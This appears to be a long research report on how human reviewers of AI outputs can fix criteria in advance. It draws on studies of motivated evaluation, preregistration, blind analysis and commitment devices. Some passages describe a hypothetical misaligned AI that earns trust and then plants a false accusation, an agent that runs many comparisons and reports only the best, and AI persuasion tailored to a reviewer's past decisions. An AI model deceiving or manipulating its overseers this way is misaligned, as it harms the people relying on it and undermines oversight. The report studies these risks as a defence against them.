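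Hiding information can work much like commitment. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) found that hiding information reduced political bias in how people evaluated research. In the payments case, the reviewer could decide whether one month of data is enough before learning which fraud filter won. This would closely resemble the child-care experiment.

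### Wanting and expecting

The child-care research also raises a problem for the idea of motivated acceptance, because it suggests that people fit their standards to what they expect more than to what they want.

People's hopes and beliefs usually agree, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parents who believe that home care is better for children but use day care, or plan to, are an exception, because they expect research to favour home care and hope that it won't. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross reported in 2011 that would-be parents in this position preferred whichever research method made day care look just as good, in line with their hopes rather than their beliefs.

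Tierney and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Ebersole's much larger sample and found the reverse. Conflicted parents judged the methods by what they believed, and their hopes didn't seem to matter. People who already had children were no more biased than people who only intended to have them, although they had more at stake. Commitment reduced the influence of prior beliefs, but the experiment couldn't show whether it would also restrain wishful thinking, because none appeared.

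Wanting an output to pass may still bias a reviewer. A parent who approves of the method in a day care study gains nothing immediate, whereas a reviewer who approves a report can launch on Monday, even without being fully convinced by it. But the evidence that committing to criteria in advance helps is stronger for reviewers who expect good work than for those who only hope for it.

Expecting good work is also partly reasonable. Suppose 90% of an AI's reports have been sound, and the reviewer finds a flaw that appears in 80% of unsound reports and 20% of sound ones. The chance that this report is sound is then 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%. If only half of the AI's reports had been sound, the chance would be 20%. A reviewer who treats the two reports differently is using the track record properly.

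It is a mistake to also let the track record change how serious the flaw seems. If the reviewer thinks "this tool is usually right, so one month of data is probably fine" and ignores the flaw, the estimate stays at 90%. The reviewer has then counted the track record twice, once in the starting estimate and again as a reason to dismiss evidence that should lower it. Deciding in advance how serious a flaw is would prevent the second use while still allowing the first.

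### High expectations of AI

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how expectations affect people's ratings of AI. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT and Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page describing the model's abilities. A third saw an accurate description, while the rest saw a description of a stronger or weaker model, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

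The descriptions influenced how people rated the models. Before starting, people who had read a description of a stronger model than theirs rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among people who had read a description of a weaker one. The gap narrowed but didn't fully close after people used the models, even though the group with the higher ratings had, on average, the worse models, since only people with a weak or middling model could see a description of a stronger one. The descriptions influenced frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else.

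The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it was described. Morabito and colleagues found that whether the model had met expectations was a good predictor of changes in people's ratings (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales), as was a change in people's confidence in working with it. The quality of the work was not a good predictor (−0.01 and 0.11). They conclude that user ratings measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model.

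That conclusion is a little too strong. The same people reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, so a pleasant session could have raised both answers. An AI judge scored the quality of the work separately, so those scores were less likely to match people's impressions. High expectations can also lower a model's ratings, which fell among people who had expected too much and rose among those who had expected too little.

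The participants also had no set criteria. They rated the model in general rather than deciding whether a piece of work met a standard, so the experiment can't show that expectations made them shift their criteria. The acronym task comes closest to measuring acceptance. In that task, people who had seen the inflated description submitted wording about twice as close to the model's own as people who had seen the modest one. They may have been quicker to accept what the model offered, but the two groups were also using different models on average.

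A reviewer who believes that the best available model wrote a report will probably start with a higher opinion of it, and reading the report may not fully correct that opinion. Criteria fixed in advance would give the reviewer something else to start from, though the reviewer could still score the report too generously on each criterion.

### Incentives to believe

The pressure on reviewers may grow as AI improves. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay on an AI safety forum, argues that people will mostly be better off believing a very capable AI and will know it, so the familiar picture of a salesman pushing a doubtful product is misleading.

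The essay describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the politician learns to listen to the AI. When the same AI later claims, falsely, that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the claim has the same helpful tone as its correct advice and looks no more suspicious. By then, the politician's staff rely on the AI too, so their opinions seem to confirm the claim.

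Competition adds to this. According to the essay, people who stop to check their AI will move more slowly than people who trust it, and will lose out to them. If a payments company spends a week on each report, a rival might launch three filters in that time. The company's reviewers would then have a reason to want reports to pass, even without a deadline.

These arguments are about the future, and the essay deliberately assumes a bad case in which the AI is trying to deceive people and no safeguards are in place. Some of its claims fit the evidence better than others. Past usefulness affects people through their expectations, which did influence them in the experiments on child care and on AI ratings. The essay's more general claim, that people believe what they have incentives to believe, is closer to the wishful thinking that Tierney and colleagues failed to find.

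The essay also identifies a weakness that has little to do with standards. The politician in it never examines the false claim because nothing distinguishes it from the true ones. Criteria can't help with an output that nobody reviews, so reviewers would have to apply them to every output of a certain kind, including the ones that seem obviously fine.

### How far hiring resembles AI review

In the commitment experiment on hiring, evaluators set their criteria before they knew the applicant's gender, so they didn't yet know whom they would prefer. People in the child-care experiment knew what they believed but not which method would support it. In both experiments, someone who wanted to bias the standard wouldn't have known which way to bias it.

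The reviewer at the payments company, by contrast, already wants the report to pass when they write the rubric. They can't be sure whether the report will be stronger on clarity or on evidence, so they would struggle to choose weights that favour it (though clarity would be a good guess for an AI report). But a low pass mark favours any report. The experiments therefore offer more support for fixing the weights early than for letting a reviewer who wants the report to pass choose the pass mark. Someone with no stake in the launch could set it instead.

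An even larger difference is that the applicants in these experiments were written descriptions, which did not adapt to the reader. Evaluators who preferred a streetwise man had to work out for themselves why a police chief should be streetwise, whereas an AI can supply the argument and tailor it to the reader. The forum essay predicts that AIs will know what kinds of evidence have convinced a person before. If a reviewer has tended to accept limited data when a deadline is close, an AI with access to their past decisions could learn to mention the deadline.

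Standards might therefore shift more in AI review than they did in hiring experiments, where nobody argued for changing them. If so, committing to criteria in advance would matter more, but the commitment would also be harder to keep. The evaluators who committed to criteria in those experiments never had to hear an applicant argue that the criteria were wrong.

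## Did preregistration limit researchers' freedom to adjust their analyses?

Preregistration probably did limit researchers' freedom when they wrote a detailed plan and somebody else checked it. Registering a study without such a plan seems to have made little difference. Most researchers who wrote plans departed from them somewhere. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing researchers who chose to preregister with researchers who did not, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them preregistration caused.

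Preregistration is meant to prevent researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data, the problem that Simmons and colleagues simulated. Suppose researchers test whether a drug changes blood pressure in either direction and get a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a useless drug would produce a difference at least this large 8% of the time. This misses the usual 5% threshold. The researchers then decide that they only ever cared whether the drug lowers blood pressure. Testing in that direction alone halves the p-value to 0.04, which meets the threshold. If they always switch to whichever direction the data favour, they will report an effect for 10% of useless drugs instead of 5%. They haven't misreported any measurement, just as a reviewer who raises the weight on clarity hasn't misjudged the fraud report. Economists and psychologists call such practices p-hacking.

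Researchers usually run the analysis and decide what counts as success, and preregistration restricts how they do both. In AI review, these jobs are separate. The agent at the payments company chooses how to compare the two filters, and the reviewer chooses the standard for accepting the report. Criteria fixed in advance restrict only the reviewer, so the agent can still try thirty comparisons and report the best one. Preregistration is therefore an imperfect analogy for fixing review criteria in advance.

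### Registry entries, plans and Registered Reports

The weakest form of preregistration is an entry in a public registry, which may record little more than the study's existence and its main outcome measure. A pre-analysis plan also lists the hypotheses, the variables, the rules for dropping data and the statistical tests. In a Registered Report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Researchers can make only minor changes to an approved plan, with the editor's permission.

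For the fraud filter, a registry entry might record that the company will compare the two filters on fraud losses. A plan would add that the comparison covers three months, leaves out disputed transactions, and counts as a success only if losses fall by at least 10%. In the equivalent of a Registered Report, the reviewer would approve that plan before the agent runs anything and promise to accept a competent report whichever filter performs better.

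Registered Reports are the closest of the three to precommitment by a reviewer, because they bind the people who judge the work as well as those who do it. Editors and reviewers agree not to reject a sound study because its result is dull, or excuse a weak one because its result is exciting.

### What a detailed plan added

The largest comparison of registry entries with plans comes from economics. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking around the threshold for statistical significance, a *z* value of 1.96. Chance alone should produce about as many results just below the threshold as just above it, so a surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance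 or that journals favoured significant results.

Among the 3,870 results in the 2022 working paper with *z* between 1.46 and 2.46, the share that were statistically significant was only about 2 percentage points lower in registered studies than in unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 1,164 of these results that came from registered studies, the share was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers had attached a plan.

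Publication bias was also smaller in registered studies that had a plan. In those studies, a significant result was an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one, compared with 2.09 times in registered studies without a plan.

These comparisons define registration and plans loosely. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as registered if the entry predated the end of the trial, so some researchers could have seen early data before registering. Only 29 of the 314 articles described trials registered before they began. Any attached document counted as a plan, however little detail it gave. Economics trials also show relatively little p-hacking, which leaves less for registration to prevent. Researchers who write a plan may also be more careful in other ways, which the comparison couldn't fully adjust for.

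Registration alone may do so little because, as Brodeur and colleagues observe, registrations often lack enough detail to restrict what researchers do once they have the data. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) examined 5,048 hypotheses from 317 trials in the main economics registry and classed only 31% of the hypotheses in an average registration as detailed. The team then asked the original researchers whether it had understood their hypotheses correctly, and they agreed in 82% of the cases where they answered. In the other 18%, the registration hadn't conveyed its author's meaning to an informed reader.

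A rubric that asks only for "adequate evidence" is much like a bare registry entry, whereas a rule such as "reject if the comparison covers less than three months" settles a decision in advance. Making the criteria specific probably matters more than simply writing them down, though the economics data can't show how specific they need to be.

### Fewer positive results

Researchers who commit in advance also tend to confirm fewer of their hypotheses. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported 96% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers and 44% of those in the Registered Reports.

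*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compares registered and unregistered studies in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The registered studies came from a specialist registry at the University of Edinburgh, whose staff review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers must state in advance how they will exclude data and what will count as acceptable evidence. Once testing begins, they cannot change or withdraw the plan. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

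The table sets this result beside earlier ones that Wiseman and Watt summarise.

| Field | Form of commitment | Positive results with commitment | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology | Registered Reports and registry plans, first hypothesis only | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology | Registered Reports and registry plans, all formal tests | 48% | 66% |
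| Psychology | Ordinary registry plans only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Parapsychology | Early version of Registered Reports, 1976–1992 | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology | Registry plans reviewed by staff | 16% | 46.6% |

Only the comparison limited to ordinary psychology registries, where researchers mostly police themselves, shows no gap. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when they involve real scrutiny and transparency. The table fits that idea, but its rows differ in field and in how the researchers counted results, so it is not a fair comparison of types of commitment. Watt also helped found the Edinburgh registry, and Wiseman and Watt themselves decided which hypotheses to count as supported.

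Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if psychic abilities don't exist, every positive result is false, and about 5% of honest tests at the usual threshold should come out positive. The rate of 16% is much closer to that than 46.6%, but still about three times as high as expected. Wiseman and Watt point to other possible causes, including poor randomisation and participants who picked up ordinary sensory cues. Researchers can commit to an analysis plan without correcting flaws like these. Some results are also missing, because researchers abandoned five of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies and had not yet reported on eight others.

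### What else could explain the gaps

In all these comparisons, the researchers chose whether to commit. Those who did may have been more cautious or have chosen riskier hypotheses. A researcher who expects a null result has a particular reason to want a Registered Report, since the journal will publish the study whatever it finds.

Publication bias is another explanation. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't bother to submit negative ones. Registered Reports both remove this bias and restrict the analysis, so comparing them with ordinary papers can't separate the two effects.

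The publication filter alone could produce the high share of positive results in ordinary papers, even if nobody adjusted an analysis. Suppose half of all tested hypotheses are true, studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, and false hypotheses pass 5% of the time. The share of positive results is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%, close to the figure for Registered Reports. Out of 1,000 such studies, 425 are positive and 575 negative. If all the positive ones are published but only 3% of the negative ones are, readers see 425 positive results and about 17 negative ones. That makes 96% positive, which matches the figure for ordinary papers.

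Researchers could not reach the same figure so easily by choosing safer hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would give positive results only 80% of the time.

The distinction matters for AI review because the two problems need different remedies. An agent that runs thirty comparisons and reports one creates a form of publication bias, and a reviewer who applies fixed criteria to the finished report won't see the other twenty-nine. The reviewer would have to ask for a record of every comparison or approve the method before the agent starts.

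A randomised trial of Registered Reports would settle much of this, but none appears to have published results. *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, an announcement from the Center for Open Science, describes a comparison that matched Registered Reports with other articles by the same lead authors and in the same journals. The researchers called this the strongest strategy available short of a randomised trial, and described the evidence for better research as preliminary.

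The closest thing to a trial of preregistration tests a smaller commitment, which covers only the extra data or analysis that reviewers request. *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review* (Haber, Errington and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers first submit a plan for this work. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before the researchers know the results. Journals randomly assign papers to this policy or to ordinary review. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, reports that a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 papers by the end of May 2025, and five had reached a final decision. These are far too few papers to measure an effect. The main outcome is the time to a decision, so even a full trial may reveal more about speed than about p-hacking, although the organisers will also count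 null results.

### How closely researchers follow their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Nobody had reviewed the plans. Claesen and colleagues set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which version was final or because basic details were missing. Six plans had no statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans throughout, one disclosed every change, and 24 made at least one change that the paper did not fully disclose.

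Some changes were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and said so. Changes to the statistical analysis and to the rules for excluding participants are more worrying, because they can decide whether a result is significant. Researchers didn't fully disclose changes to the analysis in 13 of the 27 studies, or changes to the exclusion rules in 12. These counts may be too low, since Claesen and colleagues gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt whenever the plan or the paper was vague.

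Larger studies have found much the same. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. In 52% of the studies, researchers left out at least one planned hypothesis, and in 57% they added one. In 18%, they changed the direction of a prediction. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed changes to the plans, particularly to data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. It found no sign that newer plans were better or that researchers followed them more closely.

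Medicine has the longest experience of registration, yet published outcomes there still often differ from the registered ones. Each trial names a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, much like the criterion a reviewer weights most heavily. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles, nearly all about clinical research, and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In one example, researchers registered sharpness of vision at six months but published the rate of new short-sightedness over three years. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them in advance, and 24 of those had a substantial discrepancy.

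A more detailed template helps people write better plans but doesn't make them follow those plans. In *Stage 2 Registered Report*, Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller (2025) studied an extensive template for psychology. The 103 plans that used it left researchers less freedom than 52 plans written on a widely used standard form, and the plans that had gone through peer review left the least. Yet Spitzer and colleagues found undeclared changes in 14 of the 19 articles that resulted from these plans. Part of the explanation may be that a detailed plan is easier to break, since a vague promise to "analyse the data appropriately" permits almost any analysis.

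Departing from a preregistered plan does not prove p-hacking. If researchers added hypotheses mainly to have something positive to report, the added hypotheses should produce significant results more often than the others. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* did not find sufficient evidence of this. Many changes may come from forgetting the plan, from a reviewer's request, or from a sensible response to a surprise in the data. But when researchers don't disclose a change, readers can't tell why they made it.

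Most of these researchers changed plans they had published under their own names, and did not fully report the changes. A reviewer of AI output should expect to do the same. Reviewers who keep their rubric in a private file have even less reason to notice that their standard has changed, because nobody else will compare the rubric with the decision.

### Who checks the plan

Preregistration rules are often not enforced. In the study by Cristea and colleagues, 60 trials were not properly registered in advance, and 24 of these appeared in journals whose instructions required advance registration.

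A randomised study suggests that giving reviewers a trial's registration details isn't enough to make its published outcomes match the registered ones. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues worked with 13 medical journals, which switched in a random order from ordinary peer review to a new procedure. Reviewers then received a sheet showing when the researchers had registered the trial and which primary outcomes they had named. Among accepted papers, the published outcomes matched clearly registered ones in 38% of cases before the switch and 40% after it. The study covered 173 accepted papers, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

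The sheet may have failed because it told reviewers the plan but made no one responsible for enforcing it. A reviewer still had to spot the mismatch and object, and an editor had to insist on a correction. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a more direct approach, in which journals assigned an extra reviewer whose only task was to compare the paper with its registration. Across 21 manuscripts, authors addressed most of the comments they received. This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so it shows that the check is practical but not how much it improves papers.

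Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues provide better evidence for active checking. In their sample of economics trials, 58% of the hypotheses still had no available result eight or nine years after registration. They randomly assigned the trials to different kinds of follow-up. Sending researchers an encouraging email and a blank form for their results did not make more results available. Other researchers received a form that already listed each hypothesis next to the closest matching result the team could find, and were asked to confirm it, correct it or explain the gap. In the two groups that received this completed form, the share of hypotheses with an available result rose by about 6 percentage points. One of these groups was also offered paid help, which made no further difference.

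The gain of six points was modest, given a gap of 58. The experiment also measured whether researchers reported results, not whether they had adjusted their analyses, and it took place long after most of the work was finished. Even so, asking a specific question about each commitment had an effect that a general reminder did not.

This evidence, together with the reviewed plans in the table and in the template study, suggests that outside enforcement is worthwhile, but only if someone has the job of comparing the decision with the commitment. At the payments company, attaching the reviewer's rubric to the approval form would resemble the sheet that Jones and colleagues tested. Having a colleague ask "your rule was three months of data and this report has one, so why did you accept it?" would be closer to what seems to work.

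### The case against plans, and the reply

Critics of preregistration argue that a plan can't replace good theory or good judgement. A vague theory doesn't imply any particular test, and choosing one early doesn't make it a good one. A plan also adds little to a precise theory, which already implies the right test. Critics say plans might do harm if they discourage researchers from thinking. Researchers who discover partway through a study that a question confused their participants should change the analysis, even if they had planned otherwise.

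Supporters often argue that preregistered plans protect researchers from hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as predictable once it is known, but this benefit may also be less certain than it sounds. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes the psychologist Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that people had taken for granted both that hindsight bias affects researchers' views of their own predictions and that preregistration is needed to prevent it.

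Defenders can accept much of this, because the best argument for preregistration rests on severity, an idea from the philosophy of science, and holds even if the plans are unwise. A claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose two teams each report a single result with a p-value of 0.03. One team ran only the test it had planned, while the other ran five independent tests and reported the one that worked. With a threshold of 5%, a false claim would pass the first team's test 5% of the time and at least one of the second team's tests about 23% of the time (by the same calculation as for the reviewer who picks a criterion afterwards). The two papers could look identical, and a reader could tell them apart only by checking a record made in advance.

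On this view, researchers can depart from the plan if they say so, because readers can then judge whether the change made the test easier to pass. One study in Claesen and colleagues' sample did this well. The researchers excluded eight participants under a planned rule and four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. They reported that the second exclusion wasn't in the plan and that the results were the same without it.

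The reply is partly convincing, but it relies on readers checking the plan, and the study by Jones and colleagues suggests that even expert reviewers who have the details may not act on them. The reply also doesn't answer the critics' main point. If the payments reviewer commits to the wrong criteria, a colleague will be able to confirm that the reviewer set them before seeing the AI's output, but the company will still launch a bad filter.

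### Hiding the answer

Physicists have another way to stop a result from influencing the analysis. In a blind analysis, they work with real data but hide the answer until they have settled the method. When they search for a rare particle decay, for example, they may hide the measurements in the range where the decay would appear and use the rest to develop their rules for selecting data.

Researchers making precise measurements can disguise the result while they work on the analysis. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, measured the magnetism of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The calculation depended on the frequency of a very accurate clock. Two people outside the team set the clock slightly off its normal frequency and kept the exact value secret. The physicists could examine their data in detail and compare analyses, but they couldn't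 tell whether the answer agreed with the theoretical prediction. They learned the clock's frequency in 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was ready.

Blind analysis addresses the complaint that plans can't anticipate surprises, because it lets researchers use their judgement without seeing the information that would bias it. If a detector malfunctions, for example, physicists can correct for it without knowing whether the correction moves the result towards the answer they hope for.

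A colleague could hide whether the new filter won by renaming the filters in the fraud report A and B and removing the recommendation and the closing section. This would only work if nothing else in the report revealed which filter was new. It also requires an answer that someone can separate from the evidence for it. A reviewer judging a computer program or a legal memo has no separate answer to hide, because they must accept or reject the output itself.

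## When do commitment devices hold, and when do people undo them?

Commitment devices, such as savings accounts that lock money away, have changed behaviour on average in several field experiments. But in most of those experiments, at least half of the people who signed up did not follow through. The device that held best had a large penalty, a modest target and an outcome that was easy to count. Reviewers face no penalty for abandoning a rubric kept in their own files, and they decide for themselves whether an output meets it.

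These experiments matter for AI review because a reviewer often can't hide the answer the way physicists do, and has to keep to a standard while reading the AI's case. Most of the experiments randomly chose who was offered a commitment device, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of preregistered and ordinary studies. But they studied saving, smoking and working, and didn't test whether commitment devices help people keep to a standard when judging something.

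### Why anyone would give up options

People who always want the same thing gain nothing by removing options, because they can ignore the ones they don't want. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) considered people whose preferences change over time, and who may therefore restrict their own later behaviour even when doing so has drawbacks. The paper begins with a quotation from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus asks to be tied up, and tied tighter if he begs for release. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up options can strengthen a person's position against an opponent, and later applied the idea to people's struggles with their own habits.

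Economists often describe the change of preference with a number, *β*, between 0 and 1. People weigh all future dates equally when they plan ahead, but when the moment comes they count later benefits at only *β* times their value. Suppose saving means giving up 60 pesos of spending today for something worth 80 pesos next month, and *β* is 0.5. The plan looks good in advance, but on the day the benefit feels like only 40 pesos, less than the 60 it costs, so the person spends the money. An immediate penalty of 20 pesos for not saving would be just enough to keep them to the plan.

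This is a simplified version of a model in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), which explains how people can choose commitments that hurt them. Someone who believes that their *β* is 0.7 expects the benefit to feel like 56 pesos, and concludes that a penalty of 4 pesos will be enough. On the day, they would need a penalty of 20, so they spend the money and also pay the 4 pesos, which leaves them worse off than if they had made no commitment. Someone who believes that their *β* is 1 sees no need for a penalty. Even people who know their true *β* may refuse one, because they would also have to pay it if they lost their income and couldn't save.

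A commitment device is hard if breaking it carries a material penalty, such as lost money, and soft if the only penalty is psychological, such as guilt. Either kind works only if the penalty outweighs the temptation to break it.

### Savings, cigarettes and data entry

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until a chosen date or until they had saved a chosen amount. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine, they got the money back. Otherwise, it went to charity.

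Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, let data entry workers in India choose a contract that halved their pay if they missed a target and gave them nothing extra if they met it. The only reason to choose it is to make oneself work harder. John's own experiment, with 913 people in the Philippines, compared the locked account with a stricter one. Clients of the stricter account promised regular deposits and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they stopped.

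The table gives the results. Most of the figures for failure come from John's review of earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Commitment | Accepted | Average effect | Adopters who did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Locked savings | 28% | Balances up 81 percentage points relative to the control group after a year | 50% made no deposit after the first |
| Giné and colleagues | Deposit lost if smoker fails the test | 11% | 3 percentage points more passed the test | 66% failed the test |
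| John | Locked savings | 42% | 148 pesos more saved | 79% made no deposit after the first |
| John | Regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | 429 pesos more saved | 55% defaulted |
| Kaur and colleagues | Half pay below a target | Chosen 36% of the time | Output up as much as from an 18% rise in pay per item | 2.6% missed the target |

A commitment device can help even when most people who adopt it fail. The smoking result is an average over everyone who was offered the account, including the 89% who declined. If the offer affected only the smokers who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11). Since 34% of them passed, only about 7% would have done so without the account. The effect also persisted in a surprise test that Giné and colleagues gave after a year. Most adopters still lost their deposit, which averaged 277 pesos among those who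 failed.

In John's experiment, adopters who defaulted lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job, could explain some defaults, but more than half came right after people opened the account. Most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan. John argues that many had chosen penalties too small to restrain them. People who were more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, chose larger penalties when they did, and defaulted less. This fits the model, but it is a correlation based on survey measures of self-knowledge. John also considers other explanations, including that marketers talked people into signing up.

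Kaur and colleagues' contracts are the exception in the table. John notes that the stakes were large and that workers chose cautious targets. Output was also easy to count, so a worker who fell short could not decide at the end of the day that the target had been met. This one experiment differs from the others in too many ways to show which feature mattered. High stakes alone can't be enough, because only 20% of people won commercial weight-loss bets in which they stood to lose $143 on average.

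### Deadlines and a retracted study

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence on self-imposed deadlines was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. It reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, that these helped somewhat, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else helped more. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026).

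In the paper's proofreading study, 60 students each corrected three documents. Those with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the end. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) examined the data file in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* and found that 18 of the 20 students with a single deadline had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents as another student. Students who did well on one document were also barely more likely to do well on the next, which is hard to believe when the tasks were so similar.

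Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. About 90% of those who could set their own binding deadlines did so. Yet people with self-set deadlines, evenly spaced deadlines or only a final deadline did not differ detectably in the errors they found, how late they were or what they earned. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people the year before had given almost the same results. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect effects as large as the original ones, which now look impossibly large,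 so they could have missed a modest benefit.

Other experiments also give little reason to expect deadlines to help. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues in which people earned $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly targets. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), students wanted deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise completion rates. Hyndman and Bisin think students put the work off until just before each deadline and then found it took longer than they had expected.

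Wertenbroch points out that there is still good evidence that people want to precommit, and the replication supports this. Similarly, people reviewing AI outputs may be glad to write criteria in advance, and may feel better for having done so, without making fewer mistakes.

### Why so few people commit

Outside experiments with deadlines, most people turn down commitment devices. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that people seldom pay much for them, and that few are on the market except those that behavioural economists or their students helped set up.

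His explanation is that commitment often isn't worthwhile, even for people who know that they procrastinate. He imagines someone with a one-hour task. The effort costs them anything from $0 to $40, depending on how busy they are that day, and each day of delay costs $5. Their *β* is 0.7. His equations give an expected cost of about $16 if they leave the date open and $20 if they commit to doing the task on the first day. For someone who never procrastinated, the expected cost would be about $15. Procrastination therefore adds about $1, while committing adds about $5 because the person can no longer wait for a less busy day.

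Adding a $5 cost for the trouble of setting up a commitment nearly eliminates the cases in which it is worthwhile. People who underestimate their own inconsistency see even less reason to commit. Laibson still expects people to accept commitments that cost them almost nothing, and Beshears, Choi and colleagues found something like this in *Self Control and Commitment*. When people divided money between a freely accessible account and a restricted one that paid the same interest, the strictest restrictions attracted the most money.

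Writing a rubric might take an hour, and reviewers who don't expect to be persuaded will see no benefit in it. The reviewers who most need a rubric may therefore be the least likely to write one. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) suggests that people don't have to foresee their own lapses if they join organisations whose members have done well and whose rules restrain them. Similarly, the payments company could require rubrics because its past launches went better with them, whether or not individual reviewers saw the need.

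### Weighing commitment against flexibility

Laibson's procrastinator gives up some useful flexibility, and so does a reviewer who fixes criteria before reading the AI's output. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) works out the best compromise for savers who expect both temptation and new information, such as learning that they suddenly need money. Savers should leave themselves less freedom when temptation is stronger and more when their circumstances vary more.

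Under certain conditions, the best rule sets a minimum level of saving and leaves people free to choose any amount above it. A later comment by Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can also include penalties that simply waste money. The idea of a minimum still applies well to AI review. A rule that the comparison must cover at least three months of data would leave the reviewer free to demand six. It would prevent only changes that make a report easier to accept, which are the changes that persuasion by an AI and a wish to launch both encourage.

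Suppose the reviewer can change the criteria after reading the AI's report. With probability *s*, the AI persuades them to relax the standard for a bad report, at a loss of *L*. With probability *q*, they discover that one of their criteria was wrong and correct it, for a gain of *G*. Being able to change the criteria then has an expected loss of *sL* and an expected gain of *qG*, so the reviewer should commit in advance if *sL* is greater than *qG*.

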